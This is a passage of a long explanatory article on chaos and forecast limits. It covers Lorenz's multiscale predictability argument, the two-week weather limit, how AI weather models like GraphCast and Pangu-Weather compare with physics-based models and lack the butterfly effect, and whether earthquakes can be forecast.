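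Palmer applies a version of this calculation to weather models. If a model can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead, and errors at each newly resolved scale grow twice as fast as at the one before, then halving the size of the grid boxes extends the forecast to 10.5 days. Halving it again extends the forecast to 12.25 days, and further halvings bring it closer to a limit of 14 days. The factor of two was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. With a factor of 2^(2/3), the limit would be about 19 days.

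### How firm the argument is

The sum is finite only if eddies get faster by a steady factor each time their size halves. Whether they do depends on how the wind's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes, which meteorologists describe by the slope of the energy spectrum. At a slope of −5/3, small eddies have enough energy to be fast, and the factor is 2^(2/3). At −3 they have so little that, in theory, eddies of all sizes take the same time, so each halving would add as much time as the last and the sum would grow without limit.

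Lorenz's model drew objections because it assumed an energy spectrum with a slope of −5/3 but used equations for two-dimensional flow, which naturally produce a slope of −3. Richard Rotunno and Chris Snyder answered much of this objection in 2008 by using equations that do produce −5/3. They found that the slope affects predictability far more than the choice of equations does.

Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) found in *Atmospheric predictability* that, even at the borderline spectral slope of −3, small eddies lost predictability slightly faster than large ones, so the forecast horizon was finite. In their version of Lorenz's model, however, each halving of eddy size shortened the predictability time by a factor of only about 1.04. The times for all eddy sizes therefore add up to about 29 times that of the largest eddy, a limit so distant that it would hardly matter to a forecaster.

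Leung and colleagues also addressed a theorem that seems to contradict Lorenz. For the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid, mathematicians have proved that a forecast can stay good for any chosen length of time if its initial error is small enough. They accept the theorem, but at slopes shallower than −3 the initial error it allows shrinks towards zero as a model includes finer eddies. It stops shrinking only when the model resolves motions so small that friction smooths them out, which is far beyond what any weather model can do. For three dimensions, Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the forecast limit is a rigorous property of the equations.

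Aircraft measurements show that the real atmosphere has both slopes, about −3 for features larger than roughly 400 km and −5/3 for smaller ones. *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability* (Sun and Zhang, 2020) combines both in one model. Errors in the model spread quickly up through the small scales, as Lorenz described, then grew at a roughly constant exponential rate at the large scales. The times below are how long the error takes to overwhelm features of each size.

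| Size of feature | Lorenz's 1969 model | Two-slope model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 5.6 days | 19.2 days |
| 5,000 km | 3.2 days | 13.8 days |
| 1,250 km | 1.1 days | 7.9 days |
| 156 km | 5.8 hours | 2.8 days |
| 39 km | 2.2 hours | 1.2 days |

The estimated forecast limits depend on how much energy the researchers assume the winds have, but the ratios between the limits for weather systems of different sizes don't. A claim that a model forecasts the weather ten days ahead should therefore state the size of the system being forecast. Ten days is plausible for a large depression but far too long for the position of a thunderstorm.

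### The two-week limit

The two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper, to which many people attribute it. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in one of the first global models had doubled every five days, and Charney's group extrapolated from that to a limit of about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

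If errors double every five days, they double 2.8 times in two weeks and grow about sevenfold, so the two-week estimate amounts to assuming that the initial error was about a seventh of the tolerance. Other experiments of the 1960s suggested a limit of at least three weeks. By 1972 Lorenz estimated that errors in the position and strength of weather systems double about every three days, which would have cut the horizon to about eight days with the same initial error. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* compares the two-week limit to Moore's law because it was a reasonable extrapolation from early results that nobody derived from basic physics.

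Later work has nevertheless ended up near the same number. Sun and Zhang estimated 13.8 days for features of 5,000 km. Vonich and Hakim cite simulations that give 15 days in the middle latitudes if forecasters cut today's initial errors tenfold. In other simulations, which compare two nearly identical runs of a detailed model, errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. The agreement is reassuring, but these studies all use models of the atmosphere, so any flaw the models share would affect all the estimates.

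These estimates are for the intrinsic limit, which would remain even with a nearly perfect model and data. The practical limit is how far ahead forecasters can predict with the models and data they have. In 2020, Sun and Zhang put the practical limit at under ten days for the middle latitudes, so forecasts could still improve by several days.

Researchers disagree about how to forecast further ahead. If small eddies are the main problem, better observations of large weather systems won't help for long. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were greatest at the largest scales. They concluded that errors in the large patterns may often limit forecasts of regional weather, regardless of the smallest eddies. Forecasters can reduce these large-scale errors.

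Vonich and Hakim question the intrinsic limit itself. They used GraphCast to adjust the initial conditions of forecasts for past weather until the forecasts fitted what had happened. Starting from these adjusted conditions, the model's forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. Nobody could have chosen those conditions without knowing the outcome, and the adjustments partly make up for GraphCast's own errors. The result is a reason to doubt that two weeks is a fixed limit, but it doesn't give forecasters a way to exceed it.

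### Forecasts that chaos allows

Forecasters cannot say which state a chaotic system will be in after a long time, but they can still estimate how likely the different states are. In the doubling rule, someone who knows the starting number to three decimal places can correctly say only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at step 100. The average of the next thousand steps is much easier to forecast, because it will usually fall between 0.47 and 0.53.

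Computer solutions of chaotic equations have the same property. Rackauckas's runs of the 1963 equations diverge from the true solution within a few dozen time units, but they stay close to some other exact solution and trace out the same overall shape. Long-run averages taken from such a run are therefore still accurate, and climatology is a forecast based on averages of this kind.

After detailed forecasts lose their skill, averaging over an ensemble of many runs can still give a forecast better than the long-run average, because it cancels some of the random error. Vonich and Hakim cite a study that found skill to about 23 days this way. Leung and colleagues attribute most of the gain beyond two weeks to averaging over time and to slowly changing parts of the climate system. One of these is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that travels eastwards around the tropics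 over a month or two. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) puts its predictability at about 27 days. Lorenz later named El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, as a source of predictability more than a month ahead.

People can't tell from forecasts like these whether it will rain on a particular afternoon, but they can still act on them. Palmer describes aid agencies that choose a threshold probability for extreme weather in advance and send food and medicine as soon as the probability in an ensemble forecast exceeds it.

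### Machine learning on chaotic equations

Simulated systems are a cleaner test of machine learning than weather, because researchers know the true rule and can produce as much data as they like. In 2018, a University of Maryland group led by Edward Ott forecast the solution of a chaotic equation, which behaves like a flickering flame front. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning's 'Amazing' Ability to Predict Chaos* reports that their forecast matched the true solution for eight Lyapunov times.

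Their method, reservoir computing, feeds measurements into a large network with fixed random connections. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the network's signals into a prediction of the next measurement. To forecast, the network uses each prediction as its next input, as GraphCast does. Points on a flame front affect mainly their neighbours, so the group gave each stretch of the front its own network, with some overlap. They trained the networks without the equation. When they combined the networks with an imperfect physical model, the forecast lasted twelve Lyapunov times.

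In 2023, William Gilpin, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, ran a larger comparison, testing 24 forecasting methods on 135 simulated chaotic systems. With plenty of data, large general-purpose networks did best, and some forecasts stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. With little data, methods with some physics built in kept an advantage. Weather is closer to the data-rich case and large earthquakes to the data-poor one, though seismologists have less reliable physics to build in than meteorologists do.

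Newer work uses systems with more than one scale. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, used another of Lorenz's toy systems, with 8 slow variables that stand for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones that stand for small-scale motion. They trained networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. The network trained on all the variables at the finest time steps learned the system's true error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network trained on only the slow variables at coarse steps.

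Removing the detail helped because the network's errors in the slow variables then grew about eight times more slowly. The network still learns how the fast variables usually affect the slow ones, but it doesn't have to forecast each fast variable. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think something similar explains why AI weather models are accurate even though they lack the butterfly effect. In the toy system, at least, a model can forecast the large patterns better by misrepresenting how errors grow.

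Yang, Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *Hierarchy of Extreme-Event Predictability in Turbulence Revealed by Machine Learning*, measured how much the horizon varies between events. They trained a network to generate ensemble forecasts of a simulated two-dimensional flow and studied 211 bursts of unusually strong swirling. For each burst, they found the earliest forecast that beat climatology. Most bursts were predictable only one to two Lyapunov times ahead, but a few were predictable more than four ahead, so an average horizon can be a poor guide to a particular event. The most predictable bursts grew out of clusters of vortices that held together for longer. Removing everything smaller than about a quarter of the flow's width from the initial conditions made little difference, so large structures set the horizon here too.

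### Reading a claim of several Lyapunov times

Rackauckas argues that many papers on forecasting chaos overstate their results, usually because the test is too short. One well-known software package estimates the parameters of the 1963 equations from data that run only to t = 3. A separate paper trains a network on data up to t = 10 and forecasts to t = 15. He makes the same complaint about Panda, a network pretrained on many simulated systems to forecast new ones, because in the example he shows, the path switches only once between the two halves of the system.

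It is easier to see how hard a test was if you convert the forecast horizon into the initial error it allows. For a forecast to last N Lyapunov times, its initial error, including the model's own errors, must be at most 1/e^N of the tolerance.

| Result | Lyapunov times | Error allowed, as a share of the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the 1963 equations from t = 10 to 15 | 4.5 | 1 in 93 |
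| Reservoir computing, 2018 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Reservoir computing with a physical model | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| Gilpin's longest forecasts | 24 | 1 in 26 billion |

Rackauckas is right that the forecast from t = 10 to 15 is a modest test, because it only needs to be accurate to about 1%. But he goes too far when he concludes that accurate forecasts of chaotic systems are impossible, and doubtful beyond a single Lyapunov time. His own 64-bit calculation stayed accurate for about 32 Lyapunov times. The 32-bit numbers that most neural networks use store about seven digits, enough for roughly 16 Lyapunov times. A forecast of eight is well within that limit, but the 100 time units that people usually plot for the 1963 equations span about 90 Lyapunov times.

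Results like these show how well the model has learned the system's rule, because a forecast in a simulation usually starts from the exact state, so nearly all of the error comes from the model. A model that forecasts accurately for eight Lyapunov times has learned the rule to within about one part in 3,000. Some researchers have recovered the 1963 equations from data, with coefficients within 0.03% of the true values. That is about the same accuracy, so it should give a similar horizon.

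Forecast horizons measured in noise-free simulations are a poor guide to forecasts from real measurements. Suppose instruments measure the starting state to within 1% of the error tolerance. A perfect model then stays within the tolerance for 4.6 Lyapunov times, and a reservoir network that lasts eight Lyapunov times in simulation does about as well. Extending the network's simulated horizon to twelve would add about 0.03 Lyapunov times to its horizon with those instruments. Most of the improvement a paper reports on noise-free data can disappear with real measurements, so a convincing test adds realistic noise to the initial state.

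Giving a forecast horizon in Lyapunov times can also mislead. Quanta Magazine gives the Lyapunov time of the weather as a few days, which suits large weather systems, while Valadão and colleagues' scaling gives a few thousandths of a second for the air near the ground. Eight Lyapunov times could therefore mean several weeks or a fortieth of a second. To judge a model's horizon, a reader needs it in hours or days, for weather features of a stated size, along with the horizon that climatology or persistence would have reached on the same cases.

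## Checking whether AI weather models get round the limit

The estimates of a two-week limit come from physics-based simulations in which tiny errors grow fast and spread to the largest weather systems. AI weather models don't contain the equations used in those simulations, and tiny errors grow much more slowly in them, so the limit might not apply to them. So far, though, they have beaten physics-based models within the limit but have not passed it. The forecasts that stayed accurate for about a month started from conditions that researchers worked out afterwards, using the weather that followed.

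### Looking for the same weather twice

One way to forecast from records alone is to find a past day that looked like today and forecast whatever followed it. Meteorologists call such a day an analogue. Lorenz looked for analogues in five years of twice-daily weather records and found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated that it would take about 10^30 years of records to find two weather patterns that match, to within observational error, over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere.

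The number is so large because the odds multiply. Suppose a weather map can be described by 30 independent features, and two unrelated maps agree on any one of them one time in ten. They would agree on all 30 one time in 10^30. For a small area with only three features, the odds are one in a thousand, and three years of daily maps should contain a match. Van den Dool made the same exception for small areas.

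Past cases that only roughly match current conditions aren't much use for forecasting. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on the US government's climate website, describes a forecast of El Niño conditions from the six most similar past cases, which had developed very differently from one another. A more sophisticated way of choosing the cases would hardly have helped, because any method leaves out something relevant and small differences often grow quickly.

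### Why a short time step needs less data

An analogue forecast can only repeat what followed a similar state in the past. A neural network fits a rule that turns one state into the next, which can take far fewer examples. Suppose each of the 30 features six hours from now is a fixed weighted sum of the 30 features now. That rule has 900 weights, and 30 past examples give 900 equations, enough to find every weight if the records are exact. The real atmosphere is more complicated than a weighted sum, so a network needs many more than 30 examples, but far fewer than 10^30.

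The step has to be short, because chaos makes the rule for a long step very hard to learn. In the doubling rule, a graph of the next value against the present one has two straight lines. The graph for ten steps ahead has 1,024, and someone learning it directly would need examples on every line. Learning a single step and applying it ten times is much easier.

A short step also makes the problem local, because over six hours the weather in one place depends mostly on its surroundings. GraphCast's training period contains about 57,000 six-hourly states, each with about a million grid points, or nearly 60 billion local examples. Neighbouring points and successive states are very similar, so there are far fewer independent examples, but still many more than there are states. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig called AI models a revival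 of analogue forecasting that probably succeeds by finding local analogues and generalising from them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that the models also learn from similar events in other parts of the world.

### AI and physics-based models on ordinary weather

AI models are now at least as good as physics-based ones at most everyday forecasting. In their October 2026 review, Beucler and colleagues conclude that AI models rival physics-based ones from the next few hours to about a month ahead. For forecasts near a month ahead, this means that the AI models' probabilities are as good or better, since neither kind of model can predict the weather on a particular day that far ahead.

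AI weather models also need much less computing. Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei, with ICON, the German weather service's physics-based model. For one start date in June 2021, the three-day errors in high-altitude winds were between 4.6 and 4.9 metres a second in every experiment, and Pangu-Weather's were slightly smaller. Each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16 core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). ICON took 2,900 on a similar grid, and 1.3 million on a grid fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms.

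The German weather service put its own AI model into full operation on 2 March 2026. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report in *AICON* that it performs about as well as ICON in routine checks against observations, especially for conditions near the ground in the short to medium range. These checks are more convincing than checks against a reanalysis, because an AI model learns to imitate the reanalysis it is trained on, including its errors.

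AI models do less well at forecasting the strength of storms. For Typhoon Saola in 2023, Beucler and colleagues found that two AI models forecast the track realistically for the first few days but struggled with the intensity. The reanalysis data they were trained on also represents storm intensity poorly. A small additional model, trained to correct the winds and pressure, recovered much of the missing skill. Unprecedented extremes are harder for AI models to forecast.

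### The missing butterfly effect

To test for the butterfly effect, Selz and Craig took ECMWF's estimate of the uncertainty in today's starting conditions, shrank it a thousandfold and ran five forecasts with each model. They measured how far the forecasts drifted apart using the variance of the winds among the five.

In the most detailed version of ICON, the variance grew by a factor of about 100,000 in the first 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather it grew about threefold in three days, leaving it about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. Because variance is a squared quantity, Pangu-Weather's forecasts differed in wind speed by about 1/300 as much as ICON's. When the researchers used the full uncertainty instead, the two models roughly agreed.

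Pangu-Weather's errors grow at nearly the same rate whatever their size. Like Lorenz's 1963 equations, the model is chaotic but has no finite limit on how far ahead it can be predicted.

In a 2026 study, Selz and Craig repeated the test on six AI models with very different designs. Besides Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, they included Microsoft's Aurora, Nvidia's FourCastNet, Google DeepMind's ensemble model GenCast, and NeuralGCM, a Google hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale motion and uses a neural network for the rest. They ran some models on both graphics chips (GPUs) and ordinary processors (CPUs). To find each model's limit, they shrank the starting error in stages and checked whether the forecast range levelled off.

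| Model | Early growth of tiny differences | Limit on the forecast range |
|---|---|---|
| ICON (physics-based) | Fast, mostly where it rains | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | Slow | None |
| FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, on CPUs | Slow | None |
| FourCastNet and GenCast, on GPUs | Slightly faster, from numerical noise | Unclear |
| NeuralGCM, on GPUs | Faster, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
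| GraphCast, on CPUs | Faster, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
| GraphCast, on GPUs | Fast, from numerical noise | About 15 days |

GraphCast's 15-day predictability limit looks realistic, but it arises for the wrong reason. In ICON the differences begin in rain clouds and spread outwards, while in GraphCast they appear as noise all over the globe. Selz and Craig think the noise probably comes from rounding, because AI models store numbers with fewer digits on GPUs, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences being tested. Lorenz had the same problem with a printout that left off the last three digits. A test of any model's predictability limit should therefore include a run on a different processor.

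In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (September 2026), Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues tested four recent models built to produce ensembles: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's own AI ensemble. They ran 50 forecasts with each model from the same June 2021 date and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The spread in all four models grew realistically at scales of 4,000 km and more, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales.

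The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than in the other tests. At 400 km, three of the four models began with about as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, which was already at its maximum, so their spread couldn't grow quickly. Only NeuralGCM's spread began well below the maximum and failed to grow, and 400 km is close to the smallest size that the model can represent. Chen and colleagues' finding about energy is clearer. The three purely neural models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale, but only NeuralGCM correctly moved energy from small scales to large ones.

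The missing effect probably does little harm to everyday forecasts. Today's starting errors are large enough to grow directly in the big weather systems, and AI models reproduce that growth quite well. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate error growth only if forecasters cut those starting errors to about a tenth of their present size. Rare situations may be exceptions, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America or a tropical cyclone turning into a mid-latitude storm.

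### How coarse data slow the growth of errors

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the models lack the butterfly effect and forecast accurately for the same reason. The models learn from reanalysis data, which leave out small, fast motions because the grid boxes are tens of kilometres wide and the time steps used are usually 6 to 24 hours apart. The researchers call this loss of detail coarse-graining.

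In their toy system of 8 slow and 256 fast variables, the researchers restored the detail in stages by training networks on either the slow variables alone or all the variables, at three different time steps. As they added detail, tiny differences grew faster and forecasts of the slow variables got worse, up to the sevenfold loss of accuracy described earlier.

Physics-based models use expert-written formulas to approximate the effects of clouds and gusts too small for their grid, and these formulas are a leading source of error. A finer grid reduces the need for them but adds small-scale motions whose errors grow fast. An AI model trained on coarse data avoids both sources of error.

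Slower error growth in a model doesn't mean that errors grow more slowly in the atmosphere. A coarse model can keep two of its own forecasts close together for weeks while both drift away from the real weather. The coarse data therefore help to explain why AI models do well within the two-week limit, but they don't show that the limit is wrong.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in a real weather model. Huawei trained four versions of Pangu-Weather on the same reanalysis, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh's team ran each one by itself and counted a forecast as skilful while its departures from climatology had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones, a common cut-off. The 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for 2.0 days. Tiny differences also grew much faster in the 1-hour version, beginning at the smallest scales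 as they should.

Some of the loss may instead come from small mistakes that the network adds at every step, since the 24-hour version reached its limit after about nine steps and the 1-hour version after 48. The fast growth of tiny differences is harder to explain that way, because both forecasts come from the same network and share most of its mistakes. But the growth didn't always occur where it was raining, and at the smallest scales the spread became larger than is physically possible. In the toy system, a shorter step did little to restore the butterfly effect when the fast variables were missing, and most small-scale motion is likewise missing from the reanalysis. The drop from 9.3 days to 2.0 probably comes from both the added mistakes and the butterfly effect, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the growth is the real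 butterfly effect.

The German weather service faced a similar choice when it built AICON. Göcke and colleagues first tried training it on eight three-hour steps in a row, but this suppressed small-scale detail, so they went back to training on single steps. Most developers train on longer forecasts to improve their main scores. AICON's good results against observations suggest that training on single steps does little harm to accuracy in the first few days.

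### Models that predict the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards, predicting each state from the one that follows it. This should be nearly impossible, because friction and mixing erase small differences over time. A backward calculation has to make those differences grow again, and any errors grow with them.

Suppose mixing halves the temperature difference between two pockets of air every hour. A measurement error of 0.01 degrees in that difference shrinks to about 0.00001 degrees after ten hours. If the calculation runs backwards in time, the difference doubles every hour, and the same error grows to more than 10 degrees over ten hours.

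The equations of the toy system blew up when the researchers ran them backwards, and so did the network trained on complete data, but the networks trained on coarse data predicted the past quite well. On the real reanalysis, a network stayed skilful for 9.1 days forwards and 6.5 days backwards. It could run backwards because the coarse data had lost most of the small, fast differences that grow explosively when run backwards.

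This is good evidence that the networks have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere. It also bears on whether they have learned physics or only how weather usually looks from one image to the next, since a sequence of images can be played in either direction. Coarse data make the weather more reversible, but not completely, because the past was consistently harder to predict than the future. Other tests that Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite show that the models learn some of the atmosphere's dynamics.

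### Rival explanations

Blurring is unlikely to be the main reason AI models lack the butterfly effect. Many models blur their forecasts because training to minimise average error favours a smooth compromise between possible outcomes. Blurring removes small-scale detail, so it could also remove the butterfly effect. But the toy networks were all trained on the same squared error, and those with complete data still showed rapid error growth. GenCast also lacks the butterfly effect, though it blurs very little.

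Selz and Craig attribute the failure to the reanalysis. Its errors are about a thousand times larger than the differences in their tests, so a network can learn from it only about the growth of large errors. They also argue that a perfectly trained network would forecast the average outcome for all the true states that a given reanalysis map could represent. If the map changed by a thousandth of its usual error, that set of states would hardly change, so the forecast would hardly change either. A network can't learn the butterfly effect from real observations either, because that would require comparing our Earth with a second, almost identical one.

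Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this by training networks on data without observational error, taken from a simplified climate model and from the toy system. The butterfly effect was still missing whenever the data were coarse, so coarse data are enough to remove it. Selz and Craig's explanation could still hold for real weather, because a reanalysis is both coarse and inaccurate. Someone could test inaccuracy alone in the toy system, with little computing, by keeping all 264 variables and adding errors as large as those in a reanalysis. If the butterfly effect disappeared, inaccurate data would be enough to remove it too.

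A third possibility is that the AI models are right, and that small-scale errors affect large weather systems less than physics-based models suggest. Vonich and Hakim argue for this view based on their experiments with GraphCast. Selz and Craig trust physics-based models more on this question, because the AI models' behaviour was physically inconsistent and varied so much from one model to another.

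### Starting conditions chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used hindsight to adjust GraphCast's starting conditions. They ran the model from the reanalysis, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, and calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the total error. They then moved every number slightly in the direction that reduced the error and ran the forecast again. They began by fitting the first two days and extended the period by three days at a time, with up to 100 rounds of adjustment at each length.

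They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. The adjustments cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. The average cut is equivalent to reducing the typical error by about 63%. In a set of 61 forecasts fitted to 32 days of weather, the error at 15 days was about the same as an ordinary forecast's at five days, and the forecasts remained measurably better than ordinary ones for 33 days.

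There are good reasons to take this seriously. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in the starting state, so the adjusted states were plausible. Vonich and Hakim adjusted only two states, six hours apart, to fit up to 128 later ones, so the adjusted states couldn't simply encode all the later ones. On average, the adjustments strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather-balloon measurements also suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in the reanalysis.

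The length of the forecasts is less impressive than it sounds, because they were fitted to weather from the period they covered. Most of the 732 forecasts were fitted to the first 14 days, and their advantage over ordinary forecasts lasted until about day 30. A forecast that closely matches the weather on day 14 is much like a new forecast started that day, which would be expected to stay useful for another week or two.

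Vonich and Hakim also gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather. If the adjustments had only corrected errors in the reanalysis, they should have helped both models about equally. Pangu-Weather's error fell by at most 21%, on day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62%. Pangu-Weather can use only one of the two adjusted states and doesn't take vertical winds as input, so the 21% may understate how much the adjustments corrected the reanalysis. Even so, a good part of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes.

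### Separating a bad start from a bad model

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tried to measure how much forecast error comes from the model rather than the starting conditions. They left the starting conditions alone and made small corrections to GraphCast's parameters, fitted separately to each ten-day stretch of weather. They compared this method with adjusting the starting conditions, using the same 36 starting dates in 2017.

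| What they adjusted | Cut in GraphCast's squared error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 79% |
| Model | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Model, with a new correction for each day | 87% |

Adjusting the model worked almost as well as adjusting the starting conditions, so a large improvement can't show which of them was wrong. Corrections with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, equivalent to about 0.004% of GraphCast's parameters, cut the error on day ten by 71%. But they were fitted to the same stretch of weather on which they were scored, so this result doesn't show that such a small correction would make GraphCast's forecasts nearly perfect in general.

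Vonich and Hakim then checked changes to the starting conditions with Pangu-Weather as well as GraphCast. They kept a change only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise changed GraphCast's parameters. The table below shows how much the adjusted starting conditions alone reduced the typical error in the height of a mid-level pressure surface, averaged over ten days.

| | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
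|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

The gap between the models fell from 64 percentage points to 10, and Pangu-Weather's forecasts improved. The improvement that both models share, between 21% and 31%, is a more reasonable estimate of what better starting conditions could achieve. If errors double every one to three days, that would extend the forecast range by about eight hours to a day and a half. The estimate may still be too high, because both models were trained on the same reanalysis and could share some of its errors.

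These results made Vonich and Hakim less sure of their earlier conclusion. They now say it is uncertain whether the 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer limit, because they can't tell how much of the correction is real and how much is overfitting.

### Finding the right start in time

Even if some of the adjusted starting conditions were closer to the truth, forecasters would need a way to find them before the weather happened. The doubling rule shows why finding them is much harder than showing that they exist. Suppose an instrument reads 0.200 and may be wrong by 0.005 either way. The possible starting values cover a range of 0.01, which nine doublings stretch to 5.12, enough to cover every value between 0 and 1 at least five times. Whatever the value at step nine, at least five starting values that fit the measurement lead exactly to it, and nobody can tell which they are until step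 nine has happened.

GraphCast's task was harder because its forecast had to match the weather at every six-hour step. But the method has the same problem, because each adjustment depends on the forecast's error, which nobody can calculate until the real weather is known.

Most of the benefit of past adjustments doesn't carry over to new forecasts. Fitting the adjustments for a ten-day forecast means waiting ten days to see the weather, but the adjustments to temperature and wind lost most of their resemblance to earlier ones within a day or two. Forecasters could apply the average adjustment in advance, but it cut GraphCast's squared error by only 1 to 2% over 30 days.

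## Looking for a warning signal in earthquake data

Today's weather observations contain much information about tomorrow's weather, and researchers disagree only about how far ahead such observations are useful. Nobody has shown that any measurement contains similar information about large earthquakes. Before building a model to forecast them, it makes sense to check whether any measurement looks different ahead of one.

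Suppose a region has a large earthquake once a century on average, so the chance in any given month is about 1 in 1,200. If some pattern appears in 60% of the months just before a large earthquake but in only 3% of other months, seeing it multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the chance to about 1 in 60. If the pattern also appears in 60% of other months, the chance stays at 1 in 1,200 and no model can use the pattern to forecast earthquakes. Researchers need both percentages, but most work on earthquake warnings has examined only the months before earthquakes.

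### What seismologists can't measure

A fault slips when the stress on it overcomes friction. Stress and friction both vary from place to place, many kilometres down. Keane, Poulet and Veveakis (2026) say in *Is Seismic Forecasting Possible with Physics-based AI?* that nobody can resolve either at depth. Researchers must infer even the slip from GPS stations at the surface.

Seismic records are also far shorter than the time between large earthquakes. In the Cascadia subduction zone, where an ocean plate slides beneath the Pacific Northwest, a magnitude 9 earthquake happens every 500 years, give or take a few hundred, and the last one was in January 1700, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Takes On Earthquake Prediction*. Geologists have dated earlier ones from layers of seabed sediment going back 10,000 years, but the layers don't show what the fault was doing in the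 weeks before.

### Why there may be no warning

The simplest model of a fault is a block pulled across a rough surface by a spring. The spring stretches until its pull exceeds friction, the block jumps forward, and the cycle starts again. If the plates stretch the spring by 3 cm a year and each jump releases 60 cm, the block jumps every 20 years, which makes the next jump easy to forecast. With two unequal blocks joined by another spring, each jump also pushes or holds back the other block, and the timing and size of the jumps can become chaotic. *Chaotic Slow Slip Events in New Zealand from two coupled slip patches* (2024) uses two linked patches of fault to explain irregular slow slip, in which a fault moves over days or weeks without strong shaking.

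In *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*, published in *Science* in 1997, Robert Geller and three colleagues went further, arguing that the Earth's crust is always close to failure, so any small earthquake may grow into a large one. Whether it does depends on fine details of stress and strength over a large volume of rock, not only near the point where the rupture begins. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, so about 1 in 10,000 of the ruptures that reach magnitude 3 also reach magnitude 7. If they all begin alike, no forecast made when a rupture starts can improve on those odds.

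Researchers infer from models that faults producing ordinary earthquakes are chaotic. Nobody has measured this, because the measurement requires pairs of similar states, and large earthquakes on any one fault are too infrequent to provide them.

Slow slip happens often enough to test whether it can be predicted. Every 12 to 14 months, part of the Cascadia plate boundary slips over several weeks, which can release as much energy as a magnitude 7 earthquake while moving the ground by only millimetres. Gualandi, Avouac and colleagues (2020), in *The predictable chaos of slow earthquakes*, searched the slip history from 2007 to 2017 for similar states, much as Lorenz had searched for similar weather maps. They concluded that the system is chaotic rather than random, that fewer than five variables are enough to describe it, and that it is predictable days to weeks ahead. The record covers only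 about nine cycles, so the estimate is rough.

Their result is less encouraging for ordinary earthquakes. In *Towards Slow Earthquakes Forecasting* (2020), the same group reasoned that if how far ahead a forecast can reach depends on how long the slip lasts, the range would be only a fraction of the 10 to 100 seconds that an earthquake above magnitude 6 takes. In Caltech's *Slow Earthquakes in Cascadia are Predictable*, Avouac suggests the range may be a few seconds but says nobody knows yet.

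### The case for a preparation phase

Other seismologists expect a fault to change before it breaks. They think an earthquake begins as slow slip on a small patch, which grows and speeds up until it is big enough to rupture at full speed. In *Slip bursts during coalescence of slow slip events in Cascadia*, Bletery and Nocquet (2020) note that laboratory experiments and simulations suggest this can happen. They used GPS to follow three areas of slow slip as they merged beneath Vancouver Island in 2013, and found that energy release rose markedly during the mergers, which lasted two to five days. They think such mergers could start an earthquake, although these didn't lead to a large one.

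*Earthquake Nucleation Size* (2019) reports that instruments have also recorded accelerating slip for weeks or months before a few large earthquakes. Some researchers argue that other earthquakes may have had signals too faint to record, and better detection gives this idea some support. *An exponential build-up in seismic energy suggests a months-long nucleation* (Hulbert, Rouet-Leduc and colleagues, 2020) cites studies that found small foreshocks before 30 to 50% of Californian earthquakes above magnitude 4.

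To answer Geller, they would also have to show that large earthquakes start differently from small ones. If the slow patch before a magnitude 8 is no bigger than the patch before a magnitude 5, people who found one could expect an earthquake but couldn't tell whether it would be large. Slow slip also usually happens without a large earthquake following it. If it has recurred in Cascadia every 14 months since 1700, it has happened there about 280 times without a great earthquake.

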